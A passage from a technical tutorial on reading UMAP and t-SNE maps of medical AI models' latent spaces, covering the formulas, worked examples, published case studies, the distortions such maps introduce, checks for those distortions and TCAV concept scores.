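UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) first builds a network of links between neighbouring patients and then arranges this network on the page. As McInnes, Healy and Melville explain in *UMAP* (2018), the algorithm starts by finding each patient's k nearest neighbours in the latent space. It gives a neighbour at distance d the weight

exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ)

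Here ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which therefore always has a weight of 1, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The algorithm searches for the σ that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k, a target that McInnes and colleagues picked by experiment.

Suppose that k is 3 and a patient's neighbours are at distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. Then ρ is 1.0 and the weights must add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A σ of about 0.75 achieves this:

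| Neighbour | Distance d | d − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Third | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 |

If the distances were 10, 15 and 30 instead, ρ would be 10, σ would be about 7.5, and the weights would be the same. UMAP scales distances separately for each patient, so a patient with a rare disease who is far from everyone else gets links as strong as those of a patient close to many routine cases.

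The two patients in a pair may give their link different weights, because each uses their own ρ and σ. UMAP combines the weights u and v into u + v − uv. If each weight is the probability that a link exists, and the two are independent, the combined weight is the probability that at least one link exists. For example, weights of 0.51 and 0.20 combine to 0.61. If the third neighbour in the table is an isolated patient whose own nearest neighbour is the patient in the example, the isolated patient gives the link a weight of 1, and the combined weight rises from 0.07 to 1. Every patient, however unusual, therefore has at least one link of full strength.

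### Placing the points on the page

UMAP then looks for positions on the page that match the links. It turns the distance between two points on the map into a similarity:

w = 1/(1 + a · dist^(2b))

The constants a and b fix the shape of the curve. With a = 1.929 and b = 0.7915, the values in *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022), two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.34, and two points three units apart have a similarity of 0.08. If v is now the combined weight of a pair's link, the cost of a layout is the sum over all pairs of

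v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))

Each pair's loss is lowest when w equals v. If the weights in the table were also the combined weights, the three neighbours would ideally be 0, 0.64 and 3.4 units from the patient. The algorithm can't place every pair at its ideal distance on a flat page, so the final positions are a compromise. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) derives this loss by treating all the links as independent, which is a simplification because two patients who are both close to a third are usually close to each other.

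The algorithm lowers the loss in many small steps. It starts from a rough layout calculated from the network of links, and in each round it uses each link with a probability equal to the link's weight. When it uses a link, it pulls the two patients together, then pushes one of them away from a few patients picked at random, because comparing every pair would take too long. Random picks work because in a large dataset they are almost always true non-neighbours, as *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) points out. With 10,000 patients and 15 neighbours each, a random pick is one of the 15 only about 0.15% of the time. The steps shrink each round until the points settle.

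The map's horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning of their own, because rotating or flipping the map would not change the distances between points or the loss computed from them.

### n_neighbors and min_dist

The setting n_neighbors is the k above. Small values preserve fine detail but tend to break the map into many pieces, while large values show the broad arrangement but average away small groups. For example, if eight patients share a rare disease and k is 50, each has at most seven neighbours from the group and at least 43 from outside it. Small values can also make noise look like structure, as McInnes and colleagues found when they ran UMAP with few neighbours on points scattered evenly at random through a cube.

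The setting min_dist controls how tightly points can pack together on the map. It changes a and b but does not change the links. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. A low value gives dense clumps, and a higher one spreads the points out so that a reader can see them individually. A cluster may therefore look tight because min_dist was set low. Anyone publishing a map should report both settings and the measure of distance.

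### How t-SNE differs

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is older than UMAP and also preserves neighbourhoods, but it works with probabilities that add up to 1. For each patient, it gives every other patient a share proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), where s is a width that the algorithm sets for that patient. The user controls the widths through the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours. It equals 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the shares p. Three equal shares have a perplexity of exactly 3, and unequal shares have a lower one. Typical settings lie between 5 and 50.

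If the three neighbours at distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 were the only other patients, a perplexity of 2 would give them shares of 65%, 34% and 1%. t-SNE then averages the two shares for each pair and divides by the number of patients, so that the values pᵢⱼ for all pairs add up to 1. On the map, it calculates 1/(1 + dist²) for each pair and divides by the total, which gives a second set of probabilities, qᵢⱼ. It moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

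Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises separating neighbours more than placing distant patients close together. If a pair with p = 0.01 sits so far apart on the map that q = 0.001, it adds 0.023 to the total. If a pair with p = 0.001 sits so close that q = 0.01, its own term is slightly negative, at −0.002. That mistake is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and less remains for other pairs. t-SNE is therefore better at keeping neighbours together than at keeping distant groups at meaningful distances. In UMAP's cost function, the second term directly penalises placing unlinked patients together. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure", and it is faster because it does not calculate a total over all pairs.

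### Reading a map

The usual first step is to colour the points by phenotype. Points with the same diagnosis may cluster in one region or be scattered across the map, and a measured value such as age may change gradually across it. Colouring the same map by other variables, including hospital and scanner, is also useful because a cluster that matches a diagnosis may match a scanner even more closely.

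Colouring the map can reveal only features recorded in the dataset, so the next step is to open the cases in a cluster and look for what they share. In Li and colleagues' data, most patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube. A clinician who opened a cluster of such radiographs might notice the tubes at once, even if the dataset did not record them. It also helps to open some cases from outside the cluster, because a feature that is just as common there does not explain why the cases cluster together.

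Single points far from any group may be rare diseases, damaged images or files with the wrong label. The search for outliers should also use distances in the latent space, because UMAP links even the most isolated patient strongly to at least one other and may draw that patient inside a cluster. Cases between two groups may be borderline or have both conditions, or the layout may have placed them there as a compromise between links to points in different parts of the map. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to check the images and notes.

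Foulon, Gray and colleagues (2025) used a map to find where a model does badly. In *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers*, they trained three networks to outline strokes on MRI scans. They then made a UMAP map of 3,563 lesions, with 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.1, and coloured each lesion by how well a network had outlined it. The map shows the shapes and positions of the lesions, not a network's activation vectors, but a clinician can read it in the same way. Unlike an average score, it shows that the simplest network, a U-Net, performed less evenly across the lesions than the other two, especially in the centre of the map, where the lesions were more varied.

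Foulon and colleagues also placed each network's predicted outlines on the map and measured how far they landed from the true ones. On a map scaled from 0 to 1, the mean distance was 0.172 for the U-Net and 0.166 for the other two. These distances are less convincing than the coloured map. UMAP rescales the distances around each point, so the same gap can represent different amounts of change in different places, even though Foulon and colleagues describe distances on the map as proportional to the differences between lesions. The U-Net also had a lower median distance (0.112) than one of the two better networks (0.117), despite its higher mean.

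### A map of diseases from health records

In some maps, the points are diseases instead of patients. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's future diagnoses from their past ones. It was trained on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Delphi-2M has a vector of 120 numbers for each of 1,270 possible entries in a record. Most of these entries are diagnosis codes, and the rest include death, sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol.

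The model uses these vectors both to encode input diagnoses and as the weights of its last layer. The logit for a disease is the dot product of the person's final vector with the disease's vector, so two diseases whose vectors point the same way have predicted rates that rise and fall together from person to person. Shmatko and colleagues made their map with UMAP, using cosine similarity, so neighbours on it should be diseases that the model predicts for the same people.

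The codes mostly grouped by chapter of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, although the model had no information about the chapters. Both types of diabetes, however, appeared near the retinal disorders and nerve damage they cause, which belong to other chapters. Cancers and precancers of the female reproductive tract also did not group by chapter. Heart attack and septicaemia (a severe infection of the blood) appeared near the point for death.

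Shmatko and colleagues found that some of the smaller groupings on the map come from how UK Biobank collected its data. The diagnoses came from general practitioners, hospitals, registries and the participants themselves, but not every person had data from every source. Hospitals recorded 93% of the septicaemia cases, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital data. Two diseases may therefore be neighbours partly because the same kind of institution records them. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's associations as causes.

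### Ages, disease stages and drugs in five language models

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped short sentences instead of patients. They gave prompts to five open language models (Llama3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B) and used UMAP to map the activation vectors at each layer. Some prompts stated an age from 1 to 100, such as "He is 20 years old", and others named symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses.

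In Llama, the ages formed a curve that bent at many intermediate layers and sometimes reversed direction. At layer 37, the curve broke between ages 17 and 18, whether the sentence began with "he", "she" or "someone". Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes age non-linearly and may represent minors as a separate group.

The bends are weak evidence for the first conclusion. UMAP mostly links each age to the ages a few years on either side, and an arc preserves these links about as well as a straight line, so a bend on the map may not exist in the latent space. Marinescu and colleagues also used linear regression to predict age from the two map coordinates. At the best layer of each model, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00, and in Llama it averaged 0.98 across all layers. At the last layer, it fell to 0.63 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen. A linear probe on the full vectors would show whether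 those two models no longer encoded age linearly at that layer or whether the linear pattern was lost only in the map. The break at 18 is less likely to be an artefact of the map, because UMAP normally pulls neighbours together. A direct test would be to compare the distance between the full vectors for 17 and 18 with the distance between those for 16 and 17.

Marinescu and colleagues also wrote nine sentences for each of four diseases, one per stage, running from "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" to death. In Llama, late stages often lay closer to the healthy state than early ones did, which they call a circular progression. To measure this, they recorded which of stages 3 to 9 lay closest to stage 1. In an orderly progression it would be stage 3. At the best layers the result was between 3.25 and 4, but averaged over all layers it was between 5.7 and 6.2 in the five models. Picking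 a stage at random would give 6 on average, so the all-layer averages suggest little order at the healthy end of the scale and are not good evidence of a circle.

The wording of the sentences may also have contributed. For Parkinson's disease, stage 7 was closest to the healthy state at most layers. Its sentence, "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", begins with "Someone is", as does the sentence for stage 1, while those for stages 2 to 6 begin with "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". With only one sentence per stage, the experiment cannot separate the effect of disease severity from that of grammar. Using several differently worded sentences for each stage would help.

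Marinescu and colleagues measured clusters with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups. A negative score means that points lie closer to another group than to their own. They calculated the scores on 30-dimensional UMAP maps, which lose less information than two-dimensional ones. The best scores were 0.24 for symptoms and 0.21 for diseases, so the groups overlapped heavily. For comparison, a point with an average distance of 2 to its own group and 2.5 to the next would score 0.2. MedGemma, the model with extra medical training, had negative scores for both symptoms and diseases. In Llama, drugs grouped better by medical specialty (0.19) than by mechanism of action (0.07), but the margins of error were about 0.1. The difference was 0.03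 or less in the other four models.

One map by Marinescu and colleagues shows how a clear cluster can lack clinical meaning. They tested Llama on 50 doses of potassium chloride, from a recommended 1,500 mg to a deadly 20,000 mg. Two groups appeared in the early layers, but they did not match the model's predictions of whether the patient would live or die. The researchers could not explain the groups. One possible explanation to check is the number of digits, since doses below 10,000 mg have four and the rest have five.

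### Lung nodules before and after retraining

The order on a map can also come from the labels used in training. In *Geometry-Supervised Visual Representation Learning for Multi-Phenotype Lesion Interpretation in Medical VLMs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the image encoder in MedGemma 1.5, a model that answers questions about medical images. They compared the original with PureEyes, a version they retrained on labelled lung nodules from a public collection of CT scans.

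The retraining set a target distance for every pair of nodules. For size, the target was 1.5 times the difference in diameter, divided by the range of diameters in the training data. If the range were 3 to 30 mm, nodules of 6 and 15 mm would have a target of 1.5 × 9/27 = 0.5. For graded features such as density, the target grew with the number of grades between the two nodules. For calcification, the target was 0 if both nodules were in the same category and 1.5 if they were not.

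Wang and colleagues then drew t-SNE maps of both versions. With the original encoder, nodules of different sizes and densities were scattered without clear order, and the categories of calcification and spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge) overlapped. With PureEyes, size and density changed gradually along a path, and the categories formed compact clusters. The maps improved similarly for margin, roundness and lobulation.

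Much of this order is by design, because the same features set the target distances and the map colours. The result is more impressive if the encoder had never seen the mapped nodules, but Wang and colleagues do not state whether it had. The original encoder could have held the same information even though its map is scattered, as in the example of the six invented patients.

A second set of maps, of small image patches, gives better evidence. PureEyes separated patches of normal lung from patches with nodules, but nodules and blood vessels still partly overlapped, even though Wang and colleagues had trained the encoder specifically to push vessels away from similar-looking tissue. They point out that a vessel in cross-section can look like a nodule on a single CT slice. Radiologists can usually tell the two apart by scrolling through adjacent slices, but the encoder received only one slice.

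Wang and colleagues also tested the model on questions about patients held out of training. With the original encoder, it answered 10.5% of the questions about nodule features correctly, with invalid answers counted as wrong. Retraining the encoder raised this to 36.6%, and adding a module that passes information about the nodule to the language model raised it to 49.9%. The full system's accuracy was 83.5% for calcification but only 34.5% for density and 27% for margin, even though the maps of all three looked well ordered.

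## What the map distorts and how to check it

A map can look well ordered even when a model performs poorly on the same features, as happened with the retrained nodule encoder. Much of what a reader notices first, such as cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters, comes more from the algorithm than from the patient data. The formulas behind UMAP and t-SNE show why.

### Size and density

UMAP scales distances separately for each patient. If the three neighbours in the earlier example were twice as far away, at 2.0, 3.0 and 6.0 instead of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, their weights would therefore still be 1, 0.51 and 0.07. In t-SNE, the width s would double along with the distances, so d²/2s² and the neighbours' shares would not change.

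A compact cluster on a UMAP plot is poor evidence that its patients are alike. If patients with one disease differ from each other twice as much as patients with another, but the two groups are otherwise identical, the links within each group are the same. UMAP therefore draws two clusters of about the same size. The area of a cluster depends more on the number of patients in it, because UMAP uses the same target spacing for linked patients everywhere on the map.

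### Gaps between clusters

In UMAP, a pair of patients without a link has v = 0, whether they just missed being neighbours or have nothing in common, and UMAP pushes both kinds of pair apart in the same way. t-SNE gives every pair a share, but the shares fall very quickly with distance. A patient ten widths away gets a share proportional to e^(−50), and one twenty widths away gets one proportional to e^(−200). Both are effectively zero, so the gap between two distant clusters depends mainly on the starting layout and on how the pushes and pulls balance.

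A flat map also can't preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other, while 1,025 points can be in a space of 1,024 dimensions. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated ten clusters in ten dimensions, with the same distance between every pair. On the t-SNE map, some of the clusters formed a ring around the others. If the clusters were diseases, a clinician might wrongly conclude that those in the middle are related to all the rest and that those on opposite sides of the ring have the least in common.

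### How a continuous spectrum becomes islands

Suppose a collection includes 500 patients with mild disease, 500 with severe disease and only 10 in between. If the algorithm links each patient to 15 neighbours, it makes about 15,000 links, and nearly all of them join mild cases to mild cases or severe cases to severe cases. Only the 150 or so links from the ten intermediate patients pull the two groups together, while the algorithm pushes apart the 250,000 pairs of one mild and one severe case. Stretching those few links adds little to the error it minimises, so the map may show two separate clusters even though the disease has no natural break.

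Tears can also appear where there are plenty of patients, because the algorithm can get stuck with two neighbours on opposite sides of another group. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, found that UMAP broke up continuous shapes in every synthetic dataset they tried. In data from developing stem cells, it also introduced breaks late in a continuous process.

Pathologists grade dysplasia, or abnormal growth, in the main cells of the outer skin on a spectrum from mild to severe. They diagnose intraepidermal carcinoma, an early skin cancer, once the abnormal cells fill the full thickness of that layer. In *Towards Highly Expressive Machine Learning Models of Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer*, Thomas, Lefevre and colleagues (2022) trained a network that compresses a tissue image into a list of 512 numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. On a UMAP map of 11,588 training images,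 mild and full-thickness dysplasia lay in opposite regions.

Thomas and colleagues then generated images from points along straight lines in the 512-dimensional latent space. The line between the vectors h₁ and h₂ of two images consists of the points (1 − t)h₁ + th₂, with t running from 0 to 1. The images changed smoothly along such lines, for example from a thin surface layer to a thick one. The UMAP map distorted the steps and directions of these paths, because UMAP is designed to preserve links between neighbours, not to keep lines straight or steps equal. An empty stretch of the map therefore does not mean that the latent space has a barrier there.

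The smooth images are only moderate evidence about the disease. The network reproduced dysplastic cells poorly, and real tissue may not follow the path between two generated images. The map may also look more continuous than the disease is, because some neighbours on it are near-copies of the same tissue. Thomas and colleagues cut overlapping images along each specimen, so that neighbouring images shared about two thirds of their area, and added a mirror image of each.

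### Proofs about t-SNE and flat maps

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map does not show how well separated the clusters are in the original data, because adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The addition multiplies each term exp(−d²/2s²) by the same factor, exp(−C/2s²), which cancels when t-SNE divides by the total to get the shares.

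The three neighbours have squared distances of 1, 2.25 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of 10.05, 10.11 and 10.44. The third neighbour was three times as far away as the first and is now only 4% further, but with a perplexity of 2 the three neighbours' shares are still 65%, 34% and 1%.

Applying this trick to every pair turns a clustered dataset into what Bergam and colleagues call an impostor, in which all the points are almost equally far apart. Their main theorem applies to any dataset whose clusters each have at least two points. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset with ε times the average silhouette score but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score of 0.01. Conversely, they prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce for a given number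 of points can come from two datasets whose distances are almost identical.

The theorems assume that the map is a stationary layout, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, but a real run may stop before reaching one. They also assume that the n points lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Any n points fit into such a space, but an impostor may need all n − 1 dimensions, so the theorems do not guarantee an exact impostor for 10,000 patients whose vectors have only 1,024 numbers.

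The main theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the map may still correctly show which points are close together. Ignoring a constant can even be useful, because independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely cancels it. So clusters on the map can be real even if they barely show in the raw distances.

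Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE maps of 2,638 blood cells and of an impostor dataset were hard to tell apart. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both, but in different positions.

They also proved that, with many points, no stationary t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme an outlier that point is in the data. In their experiments, the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

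Changing the algorithm does not remove the problem entirely. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, call a map faithful if there is a distance r such that all neighbours lie closer than r and all other pairs lie at least αr apart. If α is below 1, some non-neighbours can lie closer together than some neighbours. They proved that, for almost all networks of n points, the number of dimensions a faithful map needs grows with log n, so two dimensions are not enough when n is large.

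"Almost all" counts every possible network equally, and most of these are random and unlike the neighbourhoods of real patients. The minimum dimension also grows slowly. For 10,000 patients with 16 links each and α = 1, the formula gives a minimum of only about 1.6, which a two-dimensional map satisfies. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the errors on a particular map still have to be measured.

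### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have made such measurements on single-cell data, where each point is a cell and its vector lists the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either list, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 neighbours. Rankings of cell types by their distance from each other had a correlation of at most 0.4 between the maps and the full space. For cells that were roughly equidistant in the full space, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew 4-fold to 200-fold on the maps.

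Chari and Pachter also tested the common practice of using these maps to check whether two batches of data mix. With one way of preparing data from mouse embryos, cells grown inside and outside the uterus were well mixed in the full space but looked more separate on the map. With another, the cells were separate in the full space but looked mixed on the map. A hospital that used a map to check whether patient data from two scanners mix could make either mistake.

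Chari and Pachter built a network that fits any dataset to the shape of an elephant in two dimensions. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that two-dimensional maps are counter-productive for exploring data.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added two measures based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map. Accuracy is how often these neighbours correctly indicate the cell's type. Recall is the share of these neighbours that are also among the cell's ten nearest in the full space. t-SNE and UMAP had accuracy above 90% and recall between 15% and 40%, compared with accuracy below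 62% and recall below 5% for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA.

Many of the cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. A poster at the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) reported that UMAP preserved large-scale trends, such as cell development, across a reasonable range of settings.

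The two sides disagree more about what a map is for than about the measurements. A cell's ten nearest neighbors on a map are mostly not the ten cells most similar to it, but they are usually of the same type. Lause and colleagues also advise against calculating anything from the map and want every finding validated in the full space. Their case for using maps to form hypotheses is stronger, provided that someone validates the findings. However, the 90% figure may not apply to medicine, because grades of one disease can differ much less than cell types do, so a map may mix them more.

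### Two runs on the same nerve fibres

UMAP picks links and non-neighbours at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) reports an experiment on 19,029 traced paths of nerve fibres in the brain, each described by 40 numbers and labelled as one of eight bundles. In one run, the map showed a bundle split in two by another bundle, but in a second run with the same settings, the split bundle was in one piece.

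To find out which picture was right, van der Hoorn and colleagues looked at the network of links that UMAP builds before it places any points. They defined two measures on this network. The first, precision, is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. In the three-neighbour example, precision is (1 + 0.51)/1.58, or 0.96, if only the third neighbour has a different diagnosis, and (0.51 + 0.07)/1.58, or 0.37, if only the nearest does.

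Recall here measures whether a group holds together, unlike the recall that Lause and colleagues measured. For each point, it equals T/(T + M), where T is the number of same-label points linked directly to it and M is the number counted as missing. The strict version counts every same-label point without a direct link as missing, while the lenient version counts only those that no chain of same-label links reaches. Suppose a patient has direct links to three of the nine others with the same disease. Strict recall is 3/9, or 0.33. Lenient recall is 1 if chains reach the other six, and 3/7, or 0.43, if they reach only two. A setting between 0 and 1 blends the two versions.

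Low precision means that the links connect points with different labels, so no layout based on them can be expected to separate the groups. High precision with low recall means that a group will probably break into several pure pieces. If lenient recall is high but the group is in pieces on the map, the layout has caused the split. The nerve bundle had a recall close to 1, so its split was an artefact. Some of its points had lower precision because they were linked to the second bundle, so the two bundles really were close.

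The measures also help in choosing settings. In a simple dataset of three clusters with 50 points each, a t-SNE perplexity of 2 gave perfect precision but broke each cluster into fragments. A perplexity of 68 gave perfect scores on all the measures, and at 149 precision fell to 0.37. For the nerve fibres, the search gave a perplexity of 606, far above the common default of 30. But if someone picks the settings that best separate a diagnosis, the separation on the resulting map is no longer independent evidence that the model distinguishes it.

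### Checking a map

The first check is to redraw the map with several random seeds and a range of settings, such as 5, 15 and 50 neighbours. If a split appears with some seeds but not others at the same settings, it is probably an artefact. Even a split that appears in every run may still be exaggerated, because all the runs use the same formula.

The next check is the share of true neighbours that the map keeps. For each patient, the analyst lists the ten nearest patients in the latent space and the ten nearest on the map, and counts the overlap. Among 10,000 patients, chance would give an overlap of about 0.1%. Colouring the map by this share shows which regions to distrust. Software can also flag suspect places. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a package that found 425 potentially fragmented neighbourhoods on a UMAP map of 10,000 points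 from a mammoth skeleton, even though the original data had only three dimensions. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a similar tool that also helps tune the map's settings.

A low share of preserved neighbours does not always mean the map is wrong. *A spectral method for assessing and combining multiple data visualizations* points out that the original data may be too noisy to be a good standard. If patients in two groups on the map keep few of their exact neighbours but the groups differ clearly in diagnosis, the map may have removed noise that scrambled the order of neighbours within each group.

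PCA is a useful comparison for UMAP because it projects every patient onto the same flat plane, so patients who are close in the latent space are also close on the map. Outliers and the broad arrangement of groups are more reliable on a PCA map than on a UMAP one, especially if the first components hold most of the variance. A gap that appears in both maps is more credible than one that appears only in UMAP. A gap missing from the PCA map may still be real, since the difference could lie in later components that the map doesn't show.

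The analyst should then test the apparent group in the full space, but an ordinary probe is not enough. The algorithm computed the group from the vectors, so a probe can often separate it from the other points even when it is an arbitrary piece of a continuous cloud. Suppose patients' scores along some direction follow a single normal distribution and are split at the mean. The means of the two halves are 1.60 of the original standard deviations apart, and each half has a standard deviation of 0.60 on the same scale. This gives a Cohen's d of about 2.6 and an AUROC of 1, although there is no gap between the halves.

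A better test of whether two groups on the map are separate is to fit the direction between them on some patients and plot other patients' scores along it. Two humps with a dip between them suggest separate groups, while a single hump suggests a continuum. To check whether the map has separated patients who are close in the latent space, the analyst can take patients on the facing edges of two islands and see whether their nearest neighbours in that space are on the other island. A group that is real in the latent space may still be of no clinical interest unless it also differs in something the model did not receive, such as a biopsy result or later survival.

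The last check is to confirm the group in new patients, preferably from another hospital. The analyst should define the rule for group membership in the full latent space beforehand, then apply it to the new patients' vectors and compare outcomes. Adding new patients to the old map is a weaker test, because a fitted map can impose false structure on new data. Chari and Pachter placed uniformly scattered random points on a UMAP map fitted to single-cell data, and the points took on a structure resembling that of the cells.

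### Methods that aim to avoid tears

EmbedOR, Saidi and colleagues' method, changes the distances before it draws the map. It starts with a network of nearest neighbours and calculates the curvature κ of each link. Curvature is 1 if the two ends share the same neighbours and −2 if their neighbourhoods are connected only by the link itself. A link with low curvature is more likely to be a chance bridge between separate groups.

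The method multiplies the length of each link by a penalty that depends on κ. With the experiments' setting, the penalty is 1 at κ = 1, 2 at κ = 0 and about 21 at κ = −1. The distance between two patients is then the length of the shortest path through the network, which tends to avoid the suspicious bridges. In blood cell data, keeping only the shortest third of the links by this measure reduced the number joining different cell types almost sevenfold.

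These distances can also reveal tears, where a map made with another method separates close neighbours. If the analyst draws the shortest third of the links on a UMAP map, a long line between two clusters suggests a tear.

The maps themselves have improved only modestly so far. In the stem cell data, the correlation between distance on the map and difference in time was 0.65 for EmbedOR, 0.63 for t-SNE and 0.61 for UMAP, though only the last two had tuned settings. Saidi and colleagues also report that EmbedOR stretches short links less than UMAP does, but they define "short" by EmbedOR's own distances, which favours their method. Their proof that these distances preserve clusters applies to a particular version of t-SNE and a simplified model of noise, not to the full EmbedOR algorithm.

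Coda and colleagues separate the steps that t-SNE performs together. Their method first finds clusters in the full space, then draws each one separately, and finally arranges the drawings by moving, rotating or flipping them without changing their shape. A single setting widens all the gaps in proportion, so a reader knows how much of the separation the analyst added. The map still depends on the clustering step, so if the algorithm divides a continuous disease into three groups, the map will show them as separate.

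## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Probes and maps describe what a model's vectors encode, but they do not show whether a finding affects the model's output. In the six-patient example, the vectors encoded the effusion, but the triage logit did not depend on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure this dependence. The method finds a direction in the latent space that represents a concept, then calculates whether a small step in that direction raises the logit for a class.

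### From example images to a direction

The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as retinal photographs with microaneurysms, and a set of random images. The frozen model turns both sets into activation vectors at one layer, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1. It is therefore the direction of a linear probe, which Kim and colleagues put to a new use.

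The examples can come from outside the model's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's outputs. A small set of examples can be enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to a network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts they tested. This fits earlier evidence that the network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

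Small image sets also make a CAV easy to overfit, because a layer usually has far more activation values than there are images. Kim and colleagues therefore measured each classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. Colours were easy to identify at every layer, while objects and people became easier in later layers.

Another check is to sort new images by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first, probably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. A clinician could sort scans in the same way to see what else a set of examples has in common.

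The comparison set also affects what a CAV means. If the comparison images are random, the direction represents everything that distinguishes the concept examples from ordinary images. For a finer distinction, an analyst can train the classifier on two related concepts, such as microaneurysms and haemorrhages, which gives a relative CAV.

### The directional derivative and the score

Let f(x) be the activation vector for input x, v the CAV, and h the function that the rest of the network uses to compute a class's logit from that vector. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

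S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))]/ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

as the step size ε shrinks to zero. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises as each coordinate increases, and its dot product with v gives the rate of change along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0)/(number of inputs in the class)

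Suppose the three invented patients with an effusion also have heart failure, and the model computes its heart failure logit as h = a(2 − b), where a and b are the two numbers in a patient's vector. The concept is pleural effusion, and its CAV is (1, 0), as calculated earlier from the difference of means. The gradient of h is (2 − b, −a), so S is 2 − b.

| Patient | Vector | Logit | Gradient | S |
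|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 | (1, −4) | 1 |
| B | (5, 2) | 0 | (0, −5) | 0 |
| C | (6, 3) | −6 | (−1, −6) | −1 |

A step towards the concept raises the logit for A, leaves it unchanged for B and lowers it for C. One of the three derivatives is positive, so the TCAV score is 1/3.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each patient's derivative, not its size. If patient A's derivative were 100 instead of 1, the score would still be 1/3. If the logit were 0.001a + b, every patient's derivative would be 0.001 and the score would be 1, the highest possible, although a full unit step along the CAV would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.50025. A high TCAV score therefore means that moving toward the concept raises the logit for most inputs, but the increase may be negligible.

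Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common when only a linear layer lies between the vectors and the logit. The gradient is then the layer's weights, which are the same for every patient, so all the derivatives have the same sign. For example, the score along this CAV is 1 for the model's original effusion logit and 0 for its triage logit.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5, the value they expected if the direction had nothing to do with the class. The test statistic is

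t = (m − 0.5)/(s/√n)

where m is the mean score, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. They also halved the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" always came out as the most important.

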